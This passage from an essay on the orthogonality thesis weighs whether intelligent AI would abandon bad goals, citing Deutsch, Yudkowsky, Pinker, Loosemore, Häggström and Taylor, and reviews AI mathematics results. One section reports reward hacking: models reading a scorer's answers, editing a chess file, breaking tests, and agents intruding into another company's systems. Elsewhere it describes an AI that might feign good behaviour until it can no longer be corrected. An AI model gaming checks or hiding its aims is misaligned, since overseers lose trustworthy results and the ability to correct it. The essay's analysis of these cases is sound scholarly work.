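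This example doesn't show that the final goal has to change. The machine's only final goal could be plentiful electricity. It might start with steam because steam looks best, then drop it years later for uranium. In between, it might become more patient with odd theories, or decide that it has been spending too much time on engineering and too little on physics. It would be changing its instrumental goals for the sake of electricity. Another of Deutsch's examples has the same difficulty. He pointed out that winning the Second World War took pure mathematics and skill at crossword puzzles, which nobody would have predicted. But the people who discovered this were trying to win the war both before and after the discovery.

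In *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, a writer who gives his name as Eli agrees with Deutsch that an AGI's goals will be ideas like its other ideas, and that it will criticise and change many of them. ("Crit rats" are critical rationalists, the followers of Popper and Deutsch.) But he argues that people can only criticise a goal by appealing to another goal they already have. A student deciding whether to become a doctor may ask how happy he would be, how many lives he would save, or whether he only wants to please his parents. If somebody urges him to spend his life painting things orange because the world would then contain more orange things, he can see that the reasoning is valid and still ignore it.

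Eli says the chain of reasons either ends in final goals or goes in a circle. He therefore expects a paperclip-maker to judge every alternative by how many paperclips it would yield, a point Häggström also made to Müller and Cannon. Eli adds that people who believe in universal computation can hardly call this mind impossible, since a universal computer could run it. Deutsch could answer that the program would run but would not be creative. He would then need to explain why not, and the uranium example doesn't give a reason.

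The paperclip-maker isn't missing any idea it needs, unlike a machine that cannot think of uranium. It could study why people find paperclips pointless, write a good essay on the subject, and still go on making them.

Deutsch's argument is much stronger against a mind that protects its goal by avoiding certain thoughts. For example, the head of a chemicals firm who can't bear to ask whether his best-selling solvent is poisonous might stop reading toxicology reports, then avoid the staff who write them, and so never hear about a reaction that would have given him a better solvent. Nobody can know beforehand what else a forbidden thought would have led to, so the harm from forbidding it is hard to limit. Deutsch's own examples of damaged creativity, such as brainwashing and the brutal training of children into conformity, are all of this kind. Whether a bad goal makes a mind less capable may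 therefore depend on how the goal stays in place. There is good reason to expect a loss if the mind has to suppress thoughts to keep the goal, but Deutsch hasn't shown that there is one if the mind simply doesn't want anything else.

He might still say that a fixed final goal would be hard to keep. Nobody in 1900 could have calculated that research on uranium would help produce electricity, so the machine couldn't have worked out all its research priorities from the goal of getting electricity. It would have had to follow hunches, and perhaps something like curiosity. A curious mind may come to care about atoms for their own sake. This is a reason to think that single-minded inventors are unlikely to stay that way, but not that they would invent less if they did.

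### Programs that prove theorems

Developers usually define a testable objective and train a program to meet it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a clear example. Deutsch's essay also predicts that this technique, though useful elsewhere, "will have to be dropped" to build an AGI, because an AGI has no fixed standard of success. If programs trained this way cannot create knowledge, they should get stuck on problems that need an idea nobody has had, and open problems in mathematics often need one. Deutsch himself did not say that such programs would be bad at mathematics.

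In October 2025 a manager at the AI company OpenAI wrongly announced that its model GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website for these problems, didn't know about. Stronger evidence came within a year. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026. Its example was an OpenAI model that had disproved Erdős's conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

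The cleanest test is a set of 68 Erdős problems that Bloom picked as the most difficult and interesting of those still open in August 2026. A solution to any of them by a person would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that five models each had one attempt at every problem, with up to $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, one by finding a counterexample, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra raised its total to five, at a cost of over $220,000.

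These few solutions are unusually well checked. People outside OpenAI settled the formal statement of each problem beforehand, and the checking software accepted a proof only if it proved that exact statement. Nobody had a solution to copy, since all 68 problems were open when Epoch AI assembled the set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), updated at the end of October, lists 17 of the 68 as solved. That count includes solutions by anybody, with or without AI, but many came from a single OpenAI release.

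OpenAI made that release on 6 October. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said the batch contained solutions to hundreds of open questions, but did not endorse them. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

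Outside checking has gone slowly since then. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, with some serious errors among them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts close to his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

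Even with a Lean proof, mathematicians must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the answer matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained about an earlier batch of ten results. A result's originality can also be in doubt. When OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, two mathematicians who had been working on it alleged that the company had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied.

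For Deutsch's argument, though, a few well-checked solutions matter more than hundreds of doubtful ones. The people who trained Astra did not know the counterexample that it found. In Deutsch's example, this would be like building a machine that came up with uranium when its builders had not thought of it. Astra also did not choose its objective, which was to prove or disprove a given statement. So a system can overcome at least some unforeseen difficulties while working towards a goal that someone else set.

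One can guess Deutsch's answer from several interviews. When Pinker called ChatGPT "pretty creative", Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. He told Patel that if a program makes a fortune by finding clever trades, the valuable idea was its designer's idea of how to search. Patel objected that some programs learn to play games almost from scratch. Deutsch conceded that a program might work out the right moves by itself in chess, but not in the economy, where he thinks most value comes from new knowledge. He could say that mathematics is like chess in this respect, because Lean supplies a fixed rule for what counts as success.

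That would be hard to reconcile with what he said in Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), that mathematics differs from physics or psychology only in its subject matter and that people create knowledge in all of them the same way, by conjecture. If so, the Erdős solutions are a problem for his view. Either the program made conjectures and criticised them, in which case training to a testable objective can produce that ability, or it found new mathematics some other way, in which case conjecture and criticism are not the only source of new knowledge.

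He could avoid the choice by denying that an unexplained proof is knowledge in the full sense. His essay reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create understanding, and Sana's *David Deutsch*, the page for another podcast interview, lists the difference between understanding and pattern matching among its themes. Some mathematicians' complaints about the October manuscripts would support this position. According to Infobae, Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI rubbish, and a colleague of Melissa Lee at Monash University couldn't understand the manuscript on a favourite problem of his. But many human proofs are also hard to follow, and a counterexample still disproves a conjecture even if it is badly written up.

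A better defence for Deutsch is that an AGI would choose its own problems, while these programs work on problems that people give them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, uses a similar standard in Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), where he says that true creativity includes formulating the right questions as well as solving a conjecture. It is unclear whether the October results fall short of this standard. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself, because those questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this.

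## The case that an intelligent AI would recognise a bad goal

Deutsch doubts that a machine devoted to making paperclips could achieve much, because it would run out of ideas. Other critics argue more simply that a machine that could write a good essay on why paperclips are pointless would be intelligent enough to stop making them.

This can mean two things. The argument from intent is that a capable AI would see that its makers never meant it to cover the world in paperclips. The argument from worth is that it would see that paperclips are not worth covering the world for, whatever its makers meant. Both arguments have the same two steps:

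1. A highly capable AI would recognise that its goal is bad (unintended, or not worth pursuing).
2. An AI that recognised this would stop pursuing the goal.

An unintended goal may still be worthwhile. An AI that gives away a medicine its owners told it to sell may be doing something worthwhile that they never wanted, while an AI that makes nerve gas for a dictator may be doing exactly what he intended. But in both arguments, step 1 is about what the AI believes and step 2 is about what motivates it, and most of the disagreement is over step 2.

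### Hibbard and the smiley faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make intelligent machines love people. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result of this learning as the values of more intelligent machines. In a draft book chapter from 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with such values might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces, because its recogniser classified each one as a smiling human.

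Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that the story contradicts itself because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. He added that even simple neural networks can learn the difference.

In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the AI's choice looks foolish only when compared with what the programmers intended. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote, so it does not review its code and reject the parts that seem wrong. If the code assigns value to whatever falls into a certain category, the AI pursues that category. While the AI is weak, it cannot make microscopic smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can, the vast number of tiny smiles outweighs the programmers' frowns.

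*Magical Categories* explains the underlying problem. A computer can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but to decide whether a new picture shows a smile, it needs a concept, and the training pictures don't determine which one. A black-and-white picture that is 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. Suppose the training set contains three smiling people marked "yes" and some frowns, cats and boats marked "no". "Smiling people" fits these examples, but so does "smiling people and microscopic smiley faces", because the set contains no microscopic smiley faces. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises.

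Hibbard is surely right that a superintelligence would know a face from a drawing of one, since it could hardly predict people otherwise. But the machine in his proposal has two notions of a smile. One is part of its general knowledge and improves as it learns. The other is in the hard-wired recogniser, which came from a simpler machine and determines what the AI values. Nothing in the 2001 design updates the recogniser as the AI's knowledge improves.

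Hibbard replied that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build a recogniser that beats human judgement. In 2004 he had also suggested that the machine should keep learning what happiness is, guided by whether the people it recognises agree. Yudkowsky thought this would only lead the AI to mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness". He also thought a perfect recogniser would not be enough, because an AI that could identify every human smile correctly might still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Such an AI would have no false belief about smiles, since the mistake would be its makers' choice of smiles as the thing to value.

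### Pinker on elementary blunders

Pinker made a similar complaint in *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He described as "self-refuting" the stories in which an AI floods a town when told to maintain the water level behind a dam, or puts everyone on a dopamine drip when asked to make people happy. These stories assume that people could be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but would give it control of the universe without testing it, and that the AI could work out how to rewire brains but would misunderstand a simple request. Pinker argued that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means in context, and that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by shooting it only in a television comedy. He also counted the ability to find the action that best satisfies several conflicting goals as part of intelligence.

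Language models have since become good at this kind of interpretation, so Pinker was right to expect that capable machines would understand ordinary requests. But understanding a request is different from wanting to carry it out, as Pinker himself argues earlier in the same article. He says that people who fear a robot takeover confuse intelligence with motivation, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He makes both points again, within a few pages, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. If goals are "extraneous" to intelligence, as he puts it, then being able to work out what its programmers meant does not make an AI want to do it. Pinker must also assume that engineers will have given the AI the goal of following people's intentions. Perhaps they can, but the AI's safety would then depend on their success rather than on its intelligence.

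Pinker's point about testing requires no assumption about what the AI wants. Developers build things in stages, test them and fix what goes wrong. Yudkowsky worries that tests would miss this fault, because a weak AI that values smiles can only get them by pleasing people. A commenter on *Magical Categories* added that a weak AI that understood its situation might deliberately behave well until nobody could correct it. Such an AI would know exactly what its makers intended and use that knowledge to pass their tests.

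### Loosemore on machines that ignore their own mistakes

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argues that an AI with an absurd plan would be too unreliable to become powerful. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he imagines programmers talking to the dopamine-drip AI, which he calls the Maverick Nanny. They tell it that its reasoning can go wrong, that a design error has plainly led it to this plan, and that the plan conflicts with everything they wanted. For the story to continue, the AI must reply that it doesn't care, because its conclusions are correct. Loosemore calls this attitude the "doctrine of logical infallibility".

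Loosemore argues that a superintelligent AI would know that the doctrine was false. It would know that many of its concepts have blurred edges, that new evidence can overturn its beliefs, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it often has to cut a search short for lack of time. It would therefore know that it was fallible while acting as if it were not. Loosemore sees no reason to think that it would ignore an inconvenient truth only once. He thinks it more likely that the AI had done so throughout its development, in which case it could never have become superintelligent.

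This is a version of the dependence claim, because the flaw that produces the absurd plan would also ruin the AI's other thinking. Loosemore directs it at AIs that reason with explicit logical statements and score each possible state of the world by how desirable it is. He prefers an approach he calls swarm relaxation, in which many simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints as well as they can. Values would then come out of the same process as thoughts, and no single line of code could go disastrously wrong. He admitted that nobody had built a complete mind this way, but he counted human minds as existing examples.

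One of the first commenters on the essay gave what has become the common reply. If the programmers write a rule, B001, that is meant to capture benevolence but doesn't, the AI may well realise that people mean something else by the word. It will still maximise B001, because that is what they programmed it to do. Loosemore answered that the commenter was only repeating the view his essay had already shown to be incoherent.

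Whether the AI is incoherent depends on what it is trying to do. If its goal is to do what the programmers meant, and it concludes that they meant dopamine drips, it is ignoring overwhelming evidence that it is wrong. Loosemore's argument works well here, since an AI that treated evidence this way would also be bad at chemistry. But if its goal is to maximise B001, its conclusion that drips would do so may be true, and it may have checked that conclusion carefully. The programmers' protests are excellent evidence of what they wanted but no evidence that drips score badly on B001, so the AI has made no error that could spread to the rest of its thinking.

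People behave like this too. A courier whose firm pays him for every attempted delivery may ring the bell of an empty house three times in one morning. He knows the firm didn't intend this, and his other skills, such as reading a map, are unaffected.

Loosemore is more persuasive about making the AI check its plans with the programmers, a safeguard that Yudkowsky had discussed. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a very good idea, but warned that an AI whose goal was to satisfy the programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why the AI hadn't checked with them before the rewiring. A firm rule to ask first would cover brain surgery as well as smiley faces, and he thought it trivial to design an AI that put this rule above efficiency. If engineers can do that, the Maverick Nanny scenario would not happen. But the AI would then stop because of the rule, not because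 it recognised that its plan was absurd.

### Müller and Cannon on the thoughts an AI could have

Müller and Cannon ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, not what its makers meant by it. They call the ability to achieve a given goal instrumental intelligence, and the broader ability that includes judging goals general intelligence. They accuse people who warn about superintelligent AI of switching between the two.

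Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. According to warnings about AI, this system could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it apparently could not work out that some things matter more than winning at Go, that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some goals are better than others. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason for this limit. A chess program that deals only with the board is harmless. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things beyond the game, as an adult does when letting a child win so that they both enjoy playing. If an AI can do that, there seems to be no reason for it to stop before considering whether the game matters.

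Müller and Cannon list four ways an intelligent AI might fail to correct a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to but never do it, reflect on them without ever revising them, or revise them without acting on the revision. They reply that humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that a general intelligence can do so, but not that every one would.

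Häggström accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, and might do so often, but he thinks it usually wouldn't revise them, because it would judge any new goal by the goals it already had. He also says that the question of which thoughts an AI could have may be about which claims it could consider or which it could come to accept. A superintelligence could consider all the claims in question, because people can, but whether it could come to accept them depends on whether they are true. His example is the claim that the Moon is made of green cheese.

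Whether the AI accepts that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer victories at Go, the claim is false and the AI will reject it. If it means a worse balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, the AI may well accept the claim, but Häggström expects it to respond with something like "Yes, but so what", because it cares about Go and not about suffering.

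Häggström suggests that people's readiness to change their goals may be a sign that they are confused about what they want. His closest human example of an AI's steadfastness is a heroin addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose. The example does not suggest that single-mindedness leads to success, but Häggström uses it only to illustrate dedication.

Müller and Cannon foresee two ways of defending this indifference. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other, so an AI reflecting on its goals would have nothing to discover. They reply that a relativist who calls human extinction a "risk" can only mean that it is bad according to his own ethics, and cannot discuss this with someone who disagrees. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical of objective moral truth, yet says he argues about the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

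The other defence is that the AI might recognise what is right without being motivated to do it. Human beings do something similar when they stay at home despite knowing they should visit a sick aunt. Müller and Cannon allow that this is possible but want an argument for it, since philosophers such as Kant held that really knowing what is right gives a person some motivation to do it.

### The man who does not mind Tuesdays

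Derek Parfit imagined a man whose goal looks irrational even though he has all his facts right. The man cares about his future comfort as most people do, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on any future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anybody, and he knows beforehand that he will.

Suppose he needs a tooth pulled. The dentist can do it on Wednesday with an anaesthetic or on Tuesday without one. On Sunday he books the Tuesday appointment, because when he plans ahead he cares about a little soreness on Wednesday but not about agony on Tuesday.

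By Bostrom's definition, this man could be extremely intelligent. He predicts the pain accurately and chooses the best means to what he cares about on Sunday. But many philosophers, Parfit among them, think he is irrational, because how bad a pain is cannot depend on the name of the day. On their view, he has a reason to avoid the agony even though he doesn't care about it, and a fully rational person would see that reason and respond to it. Some people extend this to machines, and say that an AI that reasoned well enough would see that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, just as the man would see that his Tuesdays matter if he were fully rational.

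Whether the man's indifference makes him less effective depends on his goals. It would hardly hinder him in writing a symphony, though he would suffer on some Tuesdays. But if he also aims to suffer as little as possible over his whole life, he will fail badly, because he will keep moving pain to Tuesdays no matter how much worse it gets.

His preferences also keep reversing. On Sunday he would pay the dentist £5 to move his appointment from Wednesday to Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he would pay £500 to move it back to Wednesday, and on Wednesday he would pay another £5 to postpone it until the following Tuesday. A paperclip-making machine's preferences don't reverse like this, since it wants paperclips every day. If the man seems irrational because of these reversals, his case doesn't support the claim that the machine is irrational too. The comparison helps only those who think that the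 day of the week is the wrong sort of thing to care about, and that paperclips are as well.

### From mathematical truth to moral truth

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Some realists argue that a superintelligence would discover these truths the way it would discover mathematical ones. An AI able to take over the world would certainly know calculus, and it would know without checking that no bachelor is married. If reasoning alone can establish truths like these, a powerful enough reasoner should be able to find the moral ones too.

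These realists point to human history. Evolution shaped our minds for survival and reproduction, but it gave us a general ability to reason, which we now use to prove theorems and to see what is wrong with ignoring Tuesdays. They grant that one can imagine a brilliant mind with a single blind spot about morality. They compare it to a genius who denies evolution but is right about everything else. One can imagine such a genius too, but nobody expects a superintelligence to turn out like that.

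The comparison with mathematics has a weakness even if moral truths exist. Bad arithmetic can make a bridge fall down, so training that favours successful results will tend to remove it from an AI. But an AI with a false view of morality can build the bridge just as well, so the pressures that make it good at mathematics need not make it good at ethics. A moral realist can answer that these pressures don't have to act on ethics directly, because they produce a general ability to reason that then works on ethics too, as it did in people.

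A related argument is that an AI would need to learn morality to predict human behaviour. It would certainly need to learn what people believe is right, but it could do so without adopting those beliefs. An atheist historian can know what Catholics in 1500 thought sinful, and predict what they would eat in Lent, without giving up meat herself.

An AI that came to believe the moral truth would still have to be motivated by it to act well. In a passage in *Superintelligence 9*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, John Danaher calls the argument that some true beliefs would move any sufficiently intelligent mind to act well the "motivating belief objection". The argument, which Hume's theory blocks, assumes that more intelligent minds have more true beliefs and that moral beliefs necessarily motivate whoever holds them.

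Danaher also weighs Bostrom's three replies that do not rely on Hume. One is that a standing desire could override the moral belief. Danaher thinks a firm moral realist will answer that moral beliefs are the ones most likely to override everything else. He finds it harder to answer the second reply, that an AI might never acquire the moral belief. He compares it to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection rewards survival, and so need not give animals true beliefs. People would probably try to make their AIs seek the truth, but an AI might still lack true beliefs about morality in particular. The third reply is that an AI might have nothing like beliefs or desires. Danaher finds this hard to imagine, though he grants that it may be possible.

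Danaher has some sympathy for the motivating belief objection, but the philosophy is so uncertain and the possible harm so great that he would proceed as if the orthogonality thesis were true.

Häggström identifies three assumptions behind the argument from worth. The first is that an objectively true morality exists. The second, which he calls moral cognitivism, is that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what that morality is. The third, which he calls moral internalism, is that any such agent that learns it will act on it. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three assumptions, and the argument fails if any of them is false. If the first has a 70% chance of being true, and each of the others has a 70% chance given that those before it are true, the chance that all three are true is about 34%.

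Häggström admits that his own reply would fail if the Tall Order were true. He had argued that a machine which gave up paperclips for something worthier could never have had paperclips as its real final goal. This assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible, which is part of what the realist denies, so he concedes that his reasoning is a little circular. He also describes intermediate positions, an idea he credits to Armstrong, in which an AI's goal might move towards one of several end points as the AI became more intelligent. There would be more end points than the single true morality but far fewer than all possible goals, so designers would have a limited choice about where the AI ended up.

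The Tall Order would not necessarily be good for people either. If the true morality were that only the total amount of pleasure matters, an AI that followed it might break human beings down and use the material for something that experiences pleasure more efficiently. Müller and Cannon also allow that a superintelligence might have moral grounds to favour human extinction.

The two arguments therefore make different assumptions about motivation. The argument from intent assumes only that the AI wants to do what its makers meant. Even a strict follower of Hume could expect to find this ordinary desire in a machine, and the question is whether training produces it. The argument from worth makes the much stronger assumption that a true belief about what is worthwhile will move any sufficiently intelligent mind, whatever it wanted before, strongly enough to displace its old goal. A single kind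 of mind for which this assumption fails is enough to show that a capable AI with a worthless goal is possible, but anyone who says that such an AI is likely has to show that the assumption fails for the minds people actually build.

### Models that take the shortcut anyway

Reward hacking gives a fairly direct test of whether an AI that recognises what people meant will do it. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems can work on their own, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one, OpenAI's model o3 was asked to make a program run faster. It wrote code that searched memory for the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated, and returned that answer as its own. When METR asked whether this was what the user had wanted, o3 said no. The model cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks and under 1%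 at a much broader set. METR thought the rates probably differed because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, told models to win at chess against a very strong program. One of them, o1-preview, wrote in its reasoning that the task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. It then edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces, and its opponent resigned. Unlike Pinker's comic robot, which misunderstands "kill the light", o1-preview chose an unfair win even though its notes show that it could tell a fair win from an unfair one.

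A model's grasp of what people want can affect what it does without reliably determining it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding problems so that the tests contradicted the written instructions and a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 did so on 76% of one set of problems. When firmly told to halt and report any faulty test, it almost stopped cheating on some problems but still cheated often on others.

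Cheating also makes it harder to say how capable a model is. METR measures a model's "time horizon". A model with a four-hour horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours. Suppose a model attempts ten such tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, which puts its horizon above four hours, and 40% if cheating counts as failure, which puts its horizon below four hours. METR (June 2026) found that the horizon it measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored the model's cheating, and did not consider the figures robust.

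In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), which investigated, judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The people who set the test hadn't meant them to attack another company, but METR's general finding about motive doesn't establish whether the agents recognised this at the time.

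All this is strong evidence against the second step of the argument from intent. Hibbard and Pinker were right that capable machines would understand what people meant, but some of these machines understand it and do something else. The evidence also counts against Loosemore. Language models are a fairer test of his view than an imaginary logical machine, because they are large neural networks, which he regarded as closer to his swarm systems than to machines built on explicit logic. They have become highly capable even though they cheat. He does have a point about reliability, since a model that fakes a faster program has not produced one. It is also possible that o3 recognised the user's intention only when METR asked about it, and not while it was working.

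The argument from worth is harder to test in this way. Researchers can check whether a model knows what a user wanted from a piece of code, because that is an ordinary fact, but they have no comparable way to check whether it has grasped an objective moral truth. If a model writes that cheating is wrong and still cheats, a moral realist can say that it may only be repeating what people often write, and that a mind which really understood this would have stopped. But a realist who says this about every AI that keeps cheating has made good behaviour a condition of understanding, and can no longer use an AI's intelligence to predict how it will behave.

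## The case that intelligence and goals are partly connected

Some people think that intelligence changes a mind's goals without determining what they become. Unlike some moral realists, they don't expect intelligence to lead every mind to the same goals. Most of them accept the claim, made by Bostrom and other defenders of the orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can go with almost any goal. But they reject the stronger claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes these two claims.

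Statisticians can draw two traits as two lines, where the cosine of the angle between them is the traits' correlation. Intelligence and goals would be uncorrelated at 90 degrees and perfectly correlated at zero degrees, where you could infer a mind's goals from its intelligence. The intermediate views roughly amount to different guesses about this angle, which nobody has measured.

### Land's single destination

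The philosopher Nick Land thinks that goals converge as intelligence grows. He starts from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's observation that almost any final goal gives an agent reasons to keep existing, avoid waste, gather resources and find new ideas. Land thinks these "basic AI drives", which most people regard as means to some further end, are the only real purposes. Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes his claim that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". In other words, every final goal began as a means to something else and came to be valued for itself. For example, parents' love for their children helped to spread genes, but parents now value their children for their own sake.

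Land expects a superintelligence to pursue more intelligence, since that improves all its other means. He doesn't expect it to care about us. Pollack thinks the account of where values come from is plausible, but he calls the claim that nobody could find purposes outside nature a statement of faith.

Even if Land is right about the origin of values, it doesn't follow that they converge, because different means can turn into different ends. A man who saves money because he fears losing his job may come to love saving, while his equally fearful sister may learn carpentry as a second trade and come to love that.

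Land also imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he could not foresee. Land argues that to refuse it, Gandhi would have to trust something more than intelligence as a guide to what to do. But Gandhi could turn down this pill and look for a safer way to become more intelligent. Land adds that minds that refuse such pills will lose to minds that take them, but this prediction could be true even if Gandhi has good reason to refuse.

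### Taylor's oblique view

In 2024 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed that more intelligence tends to change a mind's values but does not make all minds' values the same, a view she called the obliqueness thesis. She rejects Land's convergence because the standard theory of ideal rationality does not specify what an agent should value, or what probability it should give a claim that no evidence could ever test. Two perfectly rational agents could therefore differ forever.

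Taylor also rejects the strong form of orthogonality, which says that giving a mind an odd goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. She thinks this view divides minds too neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which intelligence doesn't change.

Taylor's model is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. It runs a market in which computer programs bet on the statements, and a theorem prover settles each bet when it finds a proof or disproof. Some statements have neither, so the bets on them stay open, and different versions of the algorithm can end up with different probabilities for them. These probabilities still change as the algorithm runs, because they have to become consistent with everything else it has worked out. Taylor suspects that values are similar, in that thinking changes them even though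 facts never settle them. This is only an analogy, since the algorithm is far too slow for practical use and nobody has shown that a capable AI would store its values this way.

Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about three degrees, close to Land's view. She adds that it is unclear what question this guess is meant to answer.

### Goals stated in concepts that change

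One of Taylor's main reasons is that an agent has to state its goals in terms of what it thinks exists, and learning can change its beliefs about what exists.

A medieval physician wants to keep her patients' four humours in balance, then studies modern medicine and learns that humours don't exist. She might decide that she had wanted healthy patients all along, pick some measurable property of the blood and call it balance, or give up medicine. Her old goal doesn't determine which she should do. AI researchers have looked for a general method of translating goals from an old model of the world into a new one, but Taylor finds none of the proposals satisfactory. If she is right, an agent that learns enough will sometimes have to change its goals because it can no longer make sense of the old ones.

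Hume had already accepted that people lose a desire based on a false belief once they see the mistake. Taylor's point goes further, because the physician still needs a goal, and the one she chooses will depend on what she has learnt.

Simple minds are also limited in which goals they can have. A comment on *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* points out that some goals don't fit into a very simple picture of the world. A thermostat can't want justice, for example, because nothing in it could represent justice. But this limit doesn't stop a brilliant mind from having a simple goal.

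The argument works best for goals whose central concept turns out to refer to nothing real. Taylor suggests that paperclips also become a less natural thing to care about as a mind comes to understand more than humans do. But a carpenter who learns that chairs are mostly empty space keeps making chairs, and can still tell when he has finished one. A paperclip-maker that learnt physics could presumably keep making paperclips too, though it might have to decide odd cases, such as whether a paperclip a millionth of a millimetre long counts.

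Thinking can also change values by showing that two cases are alike. The philosopher Peter Singer asked why people who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child would not give the cost of those clothes to save a child abroad. Some people who can't find a relevant difference begin to give money away. Taylor thinks it is hard to say that such a person has learnt new facts but kept the same values. But this kind of reflection requires several values that can conflict, or a value applied unevenly. A machine that cares equally about every paperclip, wherever it is, has much less inconsistency to correct.

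### Trading beliefs against goals

Taylor's other main reason is that an agent's choices may not show where its beliefs end and its values begin.

Ruth and Owen run identical market stalls, and each morning they decide whether to stock ice cream or umbrellas. Ruth thinks sunshine and rain are equally likely. Owen thinks the chance of sunshine is one in four, but he cares twice as much as Ruth does about sales in sunshine and two-thirds as much about sales in rain.

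| | Chance of sunshine | Ice cream: value in sunshine, in rain | Ice cream: expected value | Umbrellas: value in sunshine, in rain | Umbrellas: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.5 | 10, 4 | 7 | 2, 9 | 5.5 |
| Owen | 0.25 | 20, 8/3 | 7 | 4, 6 | 5.5 |

Ruth's expected value for ice cream is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Owen's is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 8/3, which is also 7. The rule for getting from her values to his is:

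new value = old value × old probability ÷ new probability

If the rule holds for everything the two could stock, they will always make the same choice. (This assumes that the weather doesn't depend on what they stock, and that neither gives any weather a probability of zero.) Offering them bets wouldn't reveal a difference either, because Owen also cares twice as much about a pound he wins in sunshine. An observer who saw only their choices could not tell whether Owen had odd beliefs with odd goals to match, or was just like Ruth.

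Taylor infers that if beliefs are not independent of intelligence, values probably aren't either, since we can redescribe one as the other. She considers this one of her weaker arguments. Someone could reply that intelligence fixes some beliefs and leaves others free, and that only the free ones are interchangeable with values. Ruth and Owen could also make identical choices even if their minds store beliefs and values separately. Owen might keep his forecast in one notebook and his preferences in another, and anyone who could read them would know exactly where he differs from Ruth.

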